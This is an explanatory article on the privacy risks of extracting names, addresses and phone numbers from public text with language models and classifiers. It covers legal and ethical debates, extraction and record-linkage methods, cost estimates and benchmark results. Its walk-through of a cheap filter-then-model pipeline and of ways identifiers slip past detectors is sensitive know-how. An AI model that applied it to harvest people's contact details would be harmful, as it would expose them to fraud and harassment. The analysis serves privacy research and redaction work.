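# Privacy risks of automatically extracting names, addresses and phone numbers from large text collections

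## What personal identifiers are and why extracting them from public text matters

A personal identifier is text that identifies a person or can be used to contact them, such as a full name, home address, phone number or personal email address. People share these details widely on the public web, in CVs, forum signatures and club newsletters, and employers, courts and schools publish many more. Software can now extract identifiers from such text in bulk, meaning that it finds them and returns them as structured data, such as a table with one row per person.

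Hospitals can use extraction to find and remove names from case notes before sharing the notes with researchers. Attackers can use it too. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied extraction by large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They list several ways an attacker could use the results, including spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient), spam calls and guessing the answers to security questions. Such fraud is plainly wrong, but lawyers and philosophers have found it harder to say whether gathering the information wrongs anyone when every fact was already public.

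### Direct identifiers and identifying combinations

Some identifiers, such as a mobile number or home address, are enough to reach a person without any further information. A full name is less specific, because many people can share it. Other details fit a great many people and identify someone only in combination. The eight categories that Liu and colleagues extract include both kinds. Name, email address, phone number and mailing address are in the first group, and occupation, affiliation, work experience and education are in the second.

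Combining a few personal details can quickly narrow down whom they describe. In a postal district with 30,000 residents whose birth dates fall at random over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible birth dates. That gives 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, almost twice the number of residents, and about 60 per cent of the residents would be the only person with theirs. Anyone who knows the district, birth date and sex of one of these residents can pick that person out of a list without knowing a name.

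American and European laws define personal information differently. "Personally identifiable information", the usual American term, has no single legal definition. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, defines it broadly as information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or together with other information linked to them. Many state laws on data breaches instead give a short list, typically a name together with a Social Security, driver's licence or bank account number. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers "personal data", which means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under that definition, a remark about somebody's punctuality is personal data if a reader could work out whom it concerns, but a state law with a short list would not cover it.

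### Extraction, memorisation and attribute inference

Software can come out with a fact about a person by three routes, which an invented rower, Marta Quill, can illustrate.

Extraction means pulling out identifiers that are already in the text a program receives. For example, a club newsletter contains the line "For boat keys, ring Marta Quill on 555-0142". Somebody gives the newsletter to a program, which returns her name in one field and her number in another.

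Suppose instead that a company trained a language model on a large web crawl that included the newsletter. A user later asks the model how to reach Marta Quill, without supplying any document, and gets 555-0142 in reply. This is an example of memorisation, in which a model reproduces training data from its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

Marta also posts under her own name about a late tram, a steep walk home and the noise of a street market, but she never mentions where she lives. A program that guesses her neighbourhood from those posts performs attribute inference, which relies on statistical links between what people disclose and what they leave out. The guess may be wrong, and nobody can confirm it from the posts alone.

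Liu and colleagues separate the three in much the same way. They set aside research on memorised text because its methods cannot recover details from pages outside a model's training data. If the club deletes the newsletter, nobody can extract the number from that page again, but a model that memorised the number still holds it. Blacking out the number in every copy would leave the details about the tram and the market in place. A chatbot that searches the web before replying is extracting, while one that answers without a search is drawing on its parameters, and the user often cannot tell which process produced an answer.

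### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score extraction with two fractions. Suppose a set of pages contains ten phone numbers. A detector returns eight strings of digits, of which six are phone numbers from the set and two are order codes.

Precision is the share of the returned items that are correct: 6 / 8 = 0.75.

Recall is the share of the items really present that the detector found: 6 / 10 = 0.60.

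F1 is their harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum: 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

The choice between F1 and an ordinary average matters when precision and recall are far apart. It seems to matter little here, where an ordinary average would give 0.675. But a detector that returned 1,000 strings of digits, including all ten phone numbers, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of those scores is about 0.5, which sounds respectable, while F1 is 0.02.

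An F1 score combines precision and recall, so it can hide the error that matters for a particular use. A clerk removing phone numbers from a court file needs high recall, because at a recall of 0.60 four in ten numbers stay readable, whatever the precision. Someone building a contact list may not mind low recall, since a number missed on one page often appears on another. If precision is low, however, strangers may get calls meant for someone else.

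### Why gathering public facts can harm

American courts faced this problem long before language models, in a dispute over criminal records. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for its files on four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released its files on three of them after they died, but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles. The journalists replied that they wanted only matters of public record.

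The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FBI in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). It saw a "vast difference" between records that somebody might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The government's lawyers called the protection people had when their records were hard to find "practical obscurity", and the Court adopted the phrase. It noted that 47 states restricted access to summaries of a person's criminal history even though the separate arrests and convictions were public. It also noted that the FBI's files, which covered more than 24 million people, sometimes included information about other people with similar names. Compiling records can therefore expose a person's own history and also link them to someone else's.

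Despite its broad language, the ruling interprets only one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the statute that opens federal agencies' records to the public. The Court noted that privacy under the Act is a separate question from privacy in a civil lawsuit or under the Constitution. The ruling does not apply to a company that gathers the same facts from the same courthouses. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but objected to the majority's blanket rule for such files, pointing out that it would cover a congressional candidate's conviction for tax fraud five years earlier.

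Practical obscurity explains why scattered facts did little damage. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005), by Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, classifies the privacy problem created by combining them as aggregation. According to the definition quoted on the Open Rights Group's page about the paper, "a piece of information here or there is not very telling", but the pieces together begin to form a portrait. In Marta Quill's case, the pieces might be the newsletter, a staff rota, a race result with her age and a sister's wedding page. Each is harmless alone, but somebody with all four would know when she is out, how to ring her and which relative to mention in a convincing lie.

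Scholars disagree about whether this harm counts as a privacy harm. María Angel and Ryan Calo have criticised Solove's approach, which treats privacy as a family of related problems with no single essence. Solove (2026) replies that what people count as privacy often determines what the law protects. Marta is equally exposed under any definition, but a court that does not consider aggregation an injury may offer her no remedy.

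In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) argued that the wrong lies in moving information from one setting to another. People tell a doctor about their health and a bank about their income, and they expect the information to stay roughly there. She used the term "contextual integrity" for when such expectations are met. The expectations also cover facts that are neither intimate nor secret. One of her examples is the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose murderer traced her through drivers' records. Drivers had supplied those details in order to drive, and the public was angry about how he found her as well as about the killing. Congress later restricted the sale of such records.

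Nissenbaum developed the idea further in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), arguing that information must suit the setting in which it is shared and be passed on only as that setting's norms allow. Applying this means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, gives an example: many patients would not mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor, but would mind the doctor selling them to a marketing company. Marta's number went to fellow rowers so they could get into the boathouse. Putting the same number in a searchable table of names and numbers changes who receives it and on what terms.

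Nissenbaum took seriously what she called the "knock-down" argument against her view, but found it vague about what people had agreed to. The argument is that if people expose a fact in public, others are free to notice it, record it, repeat it and profit from it, and a rule against this would restrict those others' freedom. Nissenbaum replied that shoppers who accept that others can see into their trolley have not thereby agreed to let a company record the contents, combine them with other records and sell the result. Lotus and Equifax relied on the knock-down argument in 1990, when they planned to sell a database on compact disc with the names, addresses and estimated incomes of about 120 million Americans. They cancelled the product after receiving some 30,000 letters of protest, but still insisted that it violated nobody's privacy.

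This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on norms, which change. Nissenbaum concedes that she has no finished theory of contexts. She also accepts that if the norms were only custom, people might get used to surveillance and the objection would no longer hold. So she ties the norms to things that are valuable independently of custom, chiefly people's autonomy and their ability to decide how close to let others come. This will not persuade a reader who doubts that a phone number in a newsletter affects either of those.

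Another objection, made by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is that scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is only automated browsing and reaches nothing that a human visitor could not read. Solove and Hartzog, in *The Great Scrape* (2025), reply that copying by hand is too slow and expensive to build a database of a whole population. Automation removes that limit, which in their view makes scraping different in kind from browsing. They do not want a ban, since search engines, journalists and researchers all depend on scraping. They also point out that "public" has several meanings. It can describe how widely a fact is known, mark a record that an authority has officially opened, or just mean "not private", which assumes what is in dispute.

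### The phone-book objection

The telephone directory is the most familiar reason to doubt that extracting personal identifiers from public text matters. Novak (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that every American city used to deliver a large book to each home listing nearly all its residents' phone numbers and addresses, and that people thought this entirely normal. If these directories did no harm, it is fair to ask why a program that finds the same information should.

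In *United States Department of Defense v. FLRA* (1994), two unions sought the home addresses of federal employees they represented, but the agencies would provide only names and work stations. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that telephone directories and voter lists often contain home addresses, but held that the employees still had a privacy interest in theirs. The Court did not decide how strong that interest was, because even a small one would outweigh a public interest in disclosure that it called "negligible, at best".

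The directory also differed from a compiled profile. It covered one area, so a searcher had to know roughly where someone lived to look them up. Subscribers could ask for an unlisted number, often for a fee. Entries gave no information about a subscriber's employer, relatives or opinions.

These differences had begun to erode well before language models. Nissenbaum reports that San Diego County sold a compact disc with the names, addresses, telephone numbers, occupations, birthplaces, birth dates and political affiliations of 1.25 million voters. She also quotes a contributor to an online forum on computer risks who in 1996 found his home address and phone number in the same record as his email address; two of the services he checked would draw a map showing his house. Sellers in the 1990s could combine these details because much of their material came from records, such as voter rolls and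 drivers' files, that clerks had already sorted into fields. Ordinary prose, such as a club newsletter, was of little use to them because somebody would have had to read it. Software can now extract personal details from such prose and join them to other records, so a person who paid for an unlisted number may still appear because a friend typed it out.

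## How software extracts identifiers from text

Software can extract identifiers by matching fixed patterns, by labelling each word with a trained classifier, or by giving a page to a language model with written instructions. The methods appeared in roughly that order. A large project can combine them, because the older ones cost much less to run. An invented notice from Marta Quill's club newsletter shows what each can recover:

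> Marta Quill tunes pianos from 8 Heron Close; email marta.quill@example.org, or ring her brother Tom on 555-0187.

The notice contains two people's names, a street address, an email address and a phone number. Only the verb "tunes" indicates an occupation. The phone number is Tom's, even though the notice is mainly about Marta.

### Regular expressions and keyword search

A regular expression is a formula for the shape of a string of characters. A simple one for email addresses is:

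`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}`

Each pair of square brackets lists permitted characters, and the plus sign after it means "one or more of these". The whole pattern matches a run of letters, digits and certain punctuation marks, then an @ sign, another run, a full stop and at least two letters. In the notice, it matches only marta.quill@example.org.

Pattern matching works well for email addresses because they all contain an @ sign, which is rare elsewhere. Phone numbers are harder to identify. A pattern for three digits, a hyphen and four digits would find a seven-digit phone number, but it would also match a spare part with the code 555-0187.

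Street addresses vary much more. A programmer might search for a number followed by a capitalised word and then "Street", "Road" or "Close". That pattern matches "8 Heron Close", but it also wrongly extracts "1998 Mill Road" from "In 1998 Mill Road flooded" and misses "the flat above the bakery". Occupations have no typical format. A list of job titles that includes "piano tuner" would miss "tunes pianos", and the entries "baker", "mason" and "cook" would also match people's surnames.

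Keyword search relies on a page's headings. The version that Liu and colleagues tested looked for headings containing words such as "email" and took the text underneath. This works on a staff page with a heading for each kind of detail, but not on the notice, which has no headings. Liu and colleagues found that traditional methods in general had particular trouble with occupations and affiliations.

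### Token classifiers

A classifier can use the words around a string as well as its shape. Developers train it on labelled texts, where it learns which wordings tend to surround each kind of identifier. The most general version is named-entity recognition, which labels the stretches of text that name people, organisations, places and similar things. The labels don't show how these things are related, so a bank is labelled "organisation" whether a person in the text works there, keeps savings there or is suing it.

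Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a classifier built specifically to detect personal information. In its model card, OpenAI (2026) lists eight categories: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None of them covers occupations, so the filter would not flag the phrase "tunes pianos".

The filter first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then computes a score for every label that each token could have. A label gives the category and the token's place in the span: begin, inside, end, or single if the span is only one token long. Tokens that belong to no identifier get the label "outside". Eight categories with four positions each, plus "outside", make 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels. If every word were one token, the correct labels for parts of the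 notice would be:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Marta | begin, private person |
| Quill | end, private person |
| tunes | outside |
| pianos | outside |
| from | outside |
| 8 | begin, private address |
| Heron | inside, private address |
| Close | end, private address |
| Tom | single, private person |

Labelling where each identifier begins and ends keeps neighbouring identifiers separate. In a crew list without commas, software could otherwise extract "Marta Quill Ada Finch" as one name.

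The simplest way to choose labels is to take the highest-scoring one for each token, but the resulting labels may not form a complete span. The table below shows invented scores for the address and omits the labels for other categories and for single-token spans.

| Token | Begin | Inside | End | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Heron | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Close | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

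"Heron" scores slightly higher as "outside" than as "inside", perhaps because the word usually means a bird. Choosing the best label for each token separately gives begin, outside, end, which scores 5.5 but is invalid because a span that has begun must continue or end at the next token. The best valid sequence is begin, inside, end, which scores 2.0 + 1.4 + 2.0 = 5.4. The high scores on either side make up for the slightly lower score at "Heron", so the filter returns the whole address.

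Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best valid sequence of labels. The algorithm moves through the text one token at a time and keeps only the best valid sequence ending in each label. It can discard the others because the score of what follows depends only on the latest label. This takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per token. Checking every sequence would be impractical, since a text of only 20 tokens has 33<sup>20</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>, possible sequences.

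The filter's decoder also adds scores for moving from one label to the next, and users can adjust these scores with six settings. Making spans easier to start and continue raises recall, while making them harder to start and continue raises precision.

OpenAI made the filter from a language model similar to gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A language model normally predicts the next token from the ones before it. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts words with one that predicts the 33 labels, and altered the model to use the text on both sides of a token. In one of OpenAI's tests, the filter found 92 per cent of phone numbers that came after a clue such as "my home landline number", but only 32 per cent of numbers that stood alone.

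The finished model is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which about 50 million are active at a time, and it labels a whole text in one pass. The filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but each of its eight layers can draw on only 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel about 1,000 tokens at most. The model therefore cannot connect a name at the top of a long page with a clue near the bottom. According to *A Look at OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, a review by PII Eraser, which sells competing software, it also cannot mark one identifier inside another, such as Marta's name within her email address.

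The filter returns separate spans with no links between them, even when the names and numbers are close together, as in the notice. Its output for the notice would list two names and one phone number, without showing that the number belongs to Tom.

### Prompted language models

A prompted language model receives a page together with instructions that describe the details to return. It writes its answer token by token, so it can fill in columns that nobody trained it to use. For the notice, a good answer would look like this:

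| Person | Relationship | Occupation | Address | Email | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Quill | sister of Tom | piano tuner | 8 Heron Close | marta.quill@example.org | none given |
| Tom (no surname given) | brother of Marta | none given | none given | none given | 555-0187 |

Liu and colleagues write extraction as ŷ = f(x, d), where the model f takes instructions x and a page d and returns an answer ŷ. To extract another kind of detail, a user only has to change the instructions, whereas adding a category to Privacy Filter requires new labelled examples and further training.

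A classifier can learn whose details to mark if its developers choose the rule beforehand. OpenAI tested the filter on SPY, a set of synthetic legal and medical questions in which only details about the person asking count as correct. At first the filter marked other people's details too. Training it on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96, although some of that gain came from learning the dataset's unusual account numbers. The retrained filter can apply only this one rule, whereas a user of a prompted model could ask for siblings' details on one run and landlords' details on the next.

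Because a prompted model writes its answer instead of marking places in the page, the answer can include text that the page does not contain. The model might change a digit in the phone number, or complete Tom's name as "Tom Quill" although he may use a different surname. Supplying the surname would be attribute inference, since the notice does not state it. Software can catch many of these errors by searching the page for each string in the answer. The same check would also reject "piano tuner", which is correct, because the phrase does not appear in the notice.

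Web pages also contain a lot of layout code, which takes up tokens and can interfere with extraction. By default, Liu and colleagues removed it with a parser, a program that separates a page's text from its code. They point out that this can also remove email addresses or phone numbers that appear in the code.

### Record linkage

Extraction produces rows of details from separate pages. To build a profile, software must decide which rows describe the same person, a step called record linkage. A shared name is weak evidence of a match. Suppose a country has 200 people named Daniel Marsh, all equally likely to appear on a web page. If the name appears on two pages, the chance that it refers to the same person both times is 1 in 200.

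Other details can improve those odds. Suppose both pages place Daniel Marsh in a town with one in 500 of the country's population. If the pages describe one man who has not moved, the towns will match. If they describe two different men, the towns will match only once in 500 times. The match therefore makes the odds 500 times higher, at 500 to 199, which is a probability of about 72 per cent. If the pages also give the same birth year, and one person in 60 was born that year, the odds rise to 30,000 to 199, a probability of over 99 per cent.

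This calculation is valid only if the details are independent, and within families they often aren't. A father and son both named Daniel Marsh may well share a town, a street address and a landline. Software that multiplies the odds for each of these will calculate that they are almost certainly one man.

Phone numbers and personal email addresses usually identify a person much more reliably than names do, but a mistake with one of them causes more errors. If software wrongly assigns Tom's number, 555-0187, to Marta, it will also link her to every other page with that number. Her profile may then include Tom's employer, or a court case in which he was the defendant.

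Software can also fail to join Marta's rows, because she appears as "M. Quill" on one page and under a married name on another. Whoever runs the software has to choose how closely rows must agree before it joins them. Police ought to require close agreement before they search a house. A fraudster sending a million messages can tolerate many false matches, and most of the harm from them falls on the strangers who get the wrong messages.

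The number of comparisons is also a problem, because a million rows make about 500 billion pairs. Software therefore usually sorts the rows into groups first, for instance by surname, and compares rows only within a group. With 1,000 groups of equal size, the total falls to about 500 million pairs. But if someone has changed surname, the rows with their old and new names will be in different groups, and the software will never compare them.

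### Redaction and extraction from the same output

A redaction tool has to find identifiers before it can remove them. If Privacy Filter labelled the whole notice correctly, its detailed output would include this list:

| Text | Label | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Quill | private_person | 0 | 11 |
| 8 Heron Close | private_address | 30 | 43 |
| marta.quill@example.org | private_email | 51 | 74 |
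| Tom | private_person | 96 | 99 |
| 555-0187 | private_phone | 103 | 111 |

Start and end are character positions in the text. After the same detection step, a program can either redact the notice by replacing the characters between each pair of positions with a placeholder, or harvest the identifiers by saving the first two columns.

OpenAI's tool can return the list and a redacted copy together. A service at UC San Diego that runs the filter returns only the 33 scores for each token, so users must work out the spans and do any masking themselves. According to the model card, the filter identifies candidate spans, and "the surrounding system decides" whether to mask them, replace them or send them to a person for review.

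Redaction software can still be used to extract identifiers even if it hides its list from users, because anyone who has both the original text and the redacted copy can compare them to see what was removed.

OpenAI announced the filter as a way to strengthen privacy, and stressed that people can run it on their own machines without sending unredacted text to a server. This is useful to a hospital with confidential case notes, but it also means that no provider can see when someone runs the filter on posts copied from a forum. The filter is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use and does not restrict what people use it for.

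In the model card's section on misuse, OpenAI warns against relying too heavily on the filter by treating its output as safe to release, using the default settings without testing them, or skipping further training where local rules are stricter or broader. The section does not mention using the filter to harvest identifiers.

The released filter marks the details of private people and is meant to leave public information alone, so it should mark Marta's address but not a governor's official residence. This makes sense for redaction, because a news archive without the names of politicians would be of little use. But a harvester who used the filter would get a list made up mainly of private people, because it would leave out many of the well-known ones. The released version has no labels for public people or their details, but OpenAI has tuned another version, for internal use, that labels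 private and public addresses separately.

PII Eraser found two more sets of labels in the source code that OpenAI published with the filter. Both sets divide email addresses, phone numbers and locations into "personal" and "other", and the larger set has separate labels for government, financial, health and vehicle identifiers. PII Eraser interprets "personal" and "other" as private and public, but "other" could also mean anyone except the person writing. OpenAI has not released a model that uses either set.

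The release probably adds little to what a determined harvester could already do. Classifiers such as spaCy, a popular free tool for named-entity recognition, were available long before it, and a prompted model returns more of what a harvester wants, including occupations and the owner of each phone number. The filter would mainly appeal to harvesters as a free way to search a very large collection for pages worth giving to a more expensive model.

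### What extraction costs

Reading a billion web pages at one minute each would keep one person busy for more than 8,000 working years.

The following calculation for a language model is illustrative. Suppose a billion pages have an average of 1,000 tokens each, which makes a trillion tokens in total. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading them all would cost:

1,000,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $100,000

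If a cheap filter first discards 99 per cent of the pages, the model reads only the remaining 10 million and the cost falls to $1,000.

A price of $0.10 is realistic. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported in September that OpenAI was charging that much for input to GPT-6 Luna, its low-cost model, and $0.50 per million tokens for output. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, a price tracker, still listed both prices on 10 October. It also gives a discount of 50 per cent for batch processing, which is for work that can wait. If the model writes an average of 50 tokens for each page it reads, the bill becomes:

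| | All pages | 1% of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Input at $0.10 per million tokens | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Output at $0.50 per million tokens | $25,000 | $250 |
| Total | $125,000 | $1,250 |
| Total with the batch discount | $62,500 | $625 |

Output length can change these figures considerably. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google, for example, bills those tokens as output. At 500 output tokens a page, output for the whole collection would cost $250,000 before any discount, more than twice as much as the input. The instructions sent with each page add to the input. The table also leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the pages, linking the rows and checking the results.

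The first filter needs little computing time if it is a regular expression. A trillion tokens of English is roughly 4 terabytes of text, which one processor core scanning 100 megabytes a second would get through in about 11 hours. But a pattern for phone numbers and email addresses discards every page that has neither, including pages that give only a person's name and street. The cheaper run is therefore better suited to making a contact list than to gathering everything about a person. The estimate also assumes that the filter passes 1 per cent of pages. If it passed 10 per cent, the total would be $12,500 before the discount.

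Prices have been falling quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, by roughly 80 per cent on 30 July, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Reading the trillion tokens with OpenAI's newest Luna model would therefore have cost about $1 million in mid-July, $200,000 in August and $100,000 by late September. OpenAI said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that "large-scale document analysis" could become economical to run broadly with the July cut.

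Some older models were already cheap. OpenAI's *Pricing* page, just before the release of GPT-6 Luna, listed GPT-5 nano at $0.05 per million input tokens, which would reduce the input cost of the full collection to $50,000. Google's cheapest comparable models cost more in August, at $0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A small company or a criminal group could afford sums of this size, and anyone interested in just one person would need far less. Reading 500 pages about Marta Quill with GPT-6 Luna would cost five cents in input. Finding the pages could cost more, since OpenAI charges one cent for each web search a model makes.

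## Benchmark tests of extraction accuracy

To compare language models with older extraction methods, Liu and colleagues needed pages for which they already knew the correct answers. They had GPT-4 write 100 invented home pages in styles such as "formal" and "geeky". They also collected real pages about celebrities and nineteenth-century American physicians, and the home pages of 100 professors of electrical engineering and computer science at four American universities. A fifth collection, of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, already had labels from an earlier project.

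One benchmark tested how accurately ten language models extracted eight kinds of personal detail. An email address or phone number counted only if it matched the correct one exactly, because an attacker cannot use one that is nearly right. The other six kinds were scored mainly with Rouge-1, which is F1 calculated over single words. Suppose Marta Quill's address is "8 Heron Close, Millford" and a model returns "6 Heron Close, Millford". Three of the four words match, so precision, recall and the Rouge-1 score are all 0.75, although a letter would go to the wrong house.

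### Language models and older methods

On the invented pages, GPT-4 did much better than regular expressions or spaCy at most kinds of detail. These are the scores in per cent:

| Detail | GPT-4 | Regular expressions | spaCy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Phone number | 98 | 36 | 24 |
| Name | 100 | 96 | 93 |
| Mailing address | 86 | 49 | 18 |
| Affiliation | 87 | 5 | 4 |
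| Occupation | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 74 | 15 | 11 |
| Work experience | 66 | 20 | 1 |

A harvester would have gained nothing on these pages by paying for a language model to extract email addresses. The model's advantage was largest for affiliations and occupations.

Larger models tended to do better, but with many exceptions. InternLM, a free model with 7 billion parameters, extracted 99 per cent of the phone numbers, one percentage point more than GPT-4. Vicuna, another free model, extracted 95 per cent with 7 billion parameters but 57 per cent with 13 billion. Rewording the instructions or converting the pages to PDF or Word files made little difference. Showing the model worked examples helped only with occupations.

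GPT-4 had written the invented pages on which it was then tested, and they were easier than real ones. Its score for phone numbers fell to 87 per cent on the professors' pages. The score of regular expressions for email addresses fell much further, from 100 to 59 per cent, partly because a third of the professors had replaced symbols with words such as "AT". GPT-4 still scored 98 per cent on email addresses. Its lowest score was 39 per cent, for the celebrities' work experience.

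Its score of 48 per cent for mailing addresses in the court cases is harder to interpret. The cases were already labelled for locations, people and organisations, and Liu and colleagues treated these labels as mailing addresses, names and work experience. A model could therefore lose marks for leaving out a town where nobody in the case received post.

### Credit for answering "none"

Liu and colleagues count "none" as correct when a page does not contain the requested detail. This is reasonable, since inventing a phone number is a mistake. But the score mixes a model's ability to find a detail with its ability to report that it is missing.

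GPT-4 scored 100 per cent for email addresses, phone numbers and mailing addresses on the pages about nineteenth-century physicians. These physicians had no email addresses, and the scores mostly measure whether a model returns nothing when there is nothing to find. They are more informative about the weaker models. Llama-2, a free model from Meta, scored 50 per cent for email addresses, so it wrongly returned something on half of the pages.

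The professors' pages have a similar problem. Three older methods scored almost the same for phone numbers: 66 per cent for keyword search, and 65 per cent each for a classifier based on the language model BERT and for the scraping tool mlscraper. The same methods scored only 17, 8 and 8 per cent on the invented pages. Probably about 65 of the 100 professors list no phone number, and the three methods got most of their score by returning nothing, which counted as correct. The professors' pages are messier than the invented ones, so the methods are unlikely to have been that much better at extracting numbers from them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some profiles lack some kinds of detail.

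If 65 of the 100 pages have no phone number, a program that always answers "none" scores 65 per cent. Regular expressions scored slightly lower, at 63 per cent, and four of the ten language models also fell below 65 per cent. GPT-4 scored 87 per cent, but its recall depends on which pages its 13 mistakes were on. It found 22 of the 35 numbers, or 63 per cent, if every mistake was on a page with a number, and all 35 if every mistake was on a page without one. Separate scores for the two kinds of page would show its actual recall.

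### Newer language models

All ten models date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them. Later studies tested newer models on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PII-Bench*, tested models from 2024 on a harder task, which required them to find each detail, classify it and assign it to the right person. The simplest texts involved only one person. The most crowded combined several descriptions and averaged 7.5 people and 51 details. The table compares F1 for finding the details alone with F1 for the whole task.

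| | One person: finding | One person: whole task | Many people: finding | Many people: whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.914 | 0.893 | 0.868 | 0.715 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.945 | 0.658 |
| Graduate students | not given | 0.972 | not given | 0.928 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between scores for finding details and scores for the whole task to classification mistakes. This is a poor explanation for the gap in texts that mention many people, because a phone number looks the same however many people are mentioned. DeepSeek-V3 scored 2 points lower on the whole task than on finding when a text mentioned one person, but 29 points lower when it mentioned many, which suggests that it often assigned details to the wrong person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4 points lower in texts with many people and came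 close to the trained graduate students. By early 2025, then, a model could already handle such texts fairly well, at least when they were synthetic.

The strictest test on real documents measured how well a tool redacts police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report with names and mentions of race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a tool they built on GPT-4.1 for this purpose, on 1,067 real reports from 88 jurisdictions. A report failed if it still contained even one name, mention of race or description of skin colour. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to find missed items and corrected its judgements using a sample labelled by people. About 3.3 per cent of the reports failed. Leading open-source tools, including OpenAI's Privacy Filter, did worse.

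Scoring whole documents is a much stricter test than scoring single identifiers. Suppose a report mentions names 50 times and a tool catches each mention with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent, so about four in ten reports would still contain at least one name. To remove every name from 96.7 per cent of such reports, the tool would have to catch about 99.93 per cent of the mentions. Harvesting names is easier because the tool needs to catch only one mention of each person.

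### OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter

OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset in six languages. The company found many mistakes in the dataset's labels and reported scores before and after correcting some of them:

| Labels | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (spans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
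| After correction | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |

For the correction, GPT-5.4 reviewed spans that the filter had marked but that were unlabelled in the dataset. It judged that about 10,000 of them were real identifiers, and OpenAI stopped counting these as errors. People checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with all of them, although a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 3 per cent.

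This procedure could only raise the filter's score. An identifier that both the dataset and the filter had missed was never reviewed, and adding it would have lowered recall. OpenAI also tried reviewing the spans that the dataset labelled and the filter missed, but the model's judgements matched people's only 85 per cent of the time, so the company did not change those labels.

The filter did worse on short synthetic sentences that OpenAI wrote to find its weaknesses than on PII-Masking-300k, where its recall was 0.98. It found 41 per cent of addresses when the preceding words indicated what they were, and 21 per cent when they did not. It found 96 per cent of email addresses even without such a clue. The sentences are not typical documents, but the results show that high recall on PII-Masking-300k does not carry over to every kind of text.

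OpenAI also disguised identifiers or put them in misleading contexts, using between 24 and 270 examples of each kind:

| Change to the text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Odd spacing | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| Digits written as words | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Misleading description, such as calling an account number a dice-roll sequence | 0.728 | 0.687 |
| Letters spelled out in the phonetic alphabet | 0.273 | 0.694 |
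| Line breaks inside the identifier | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| "At" or "dot" in place of symbols | 0.561 | 0.976 |

The filter's precision was low for the phonetic alphabet because words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like people's names. In another test, a text introduced a code word for an account number and much later used the code word beside the number. The filter's recall fell as the distance between the two passages grew.

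### Independent comparisons of detectors

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 sets of test data without further training. He compared it with Presidio, a widely used free tool that combines patterns with spaCy, and GLiNER, a classifier whose users can name the categories they want. He also tested GPT-4o on six English datasets. The scores below are F1 for spans:

| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
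|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron-PII (general) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (financial) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
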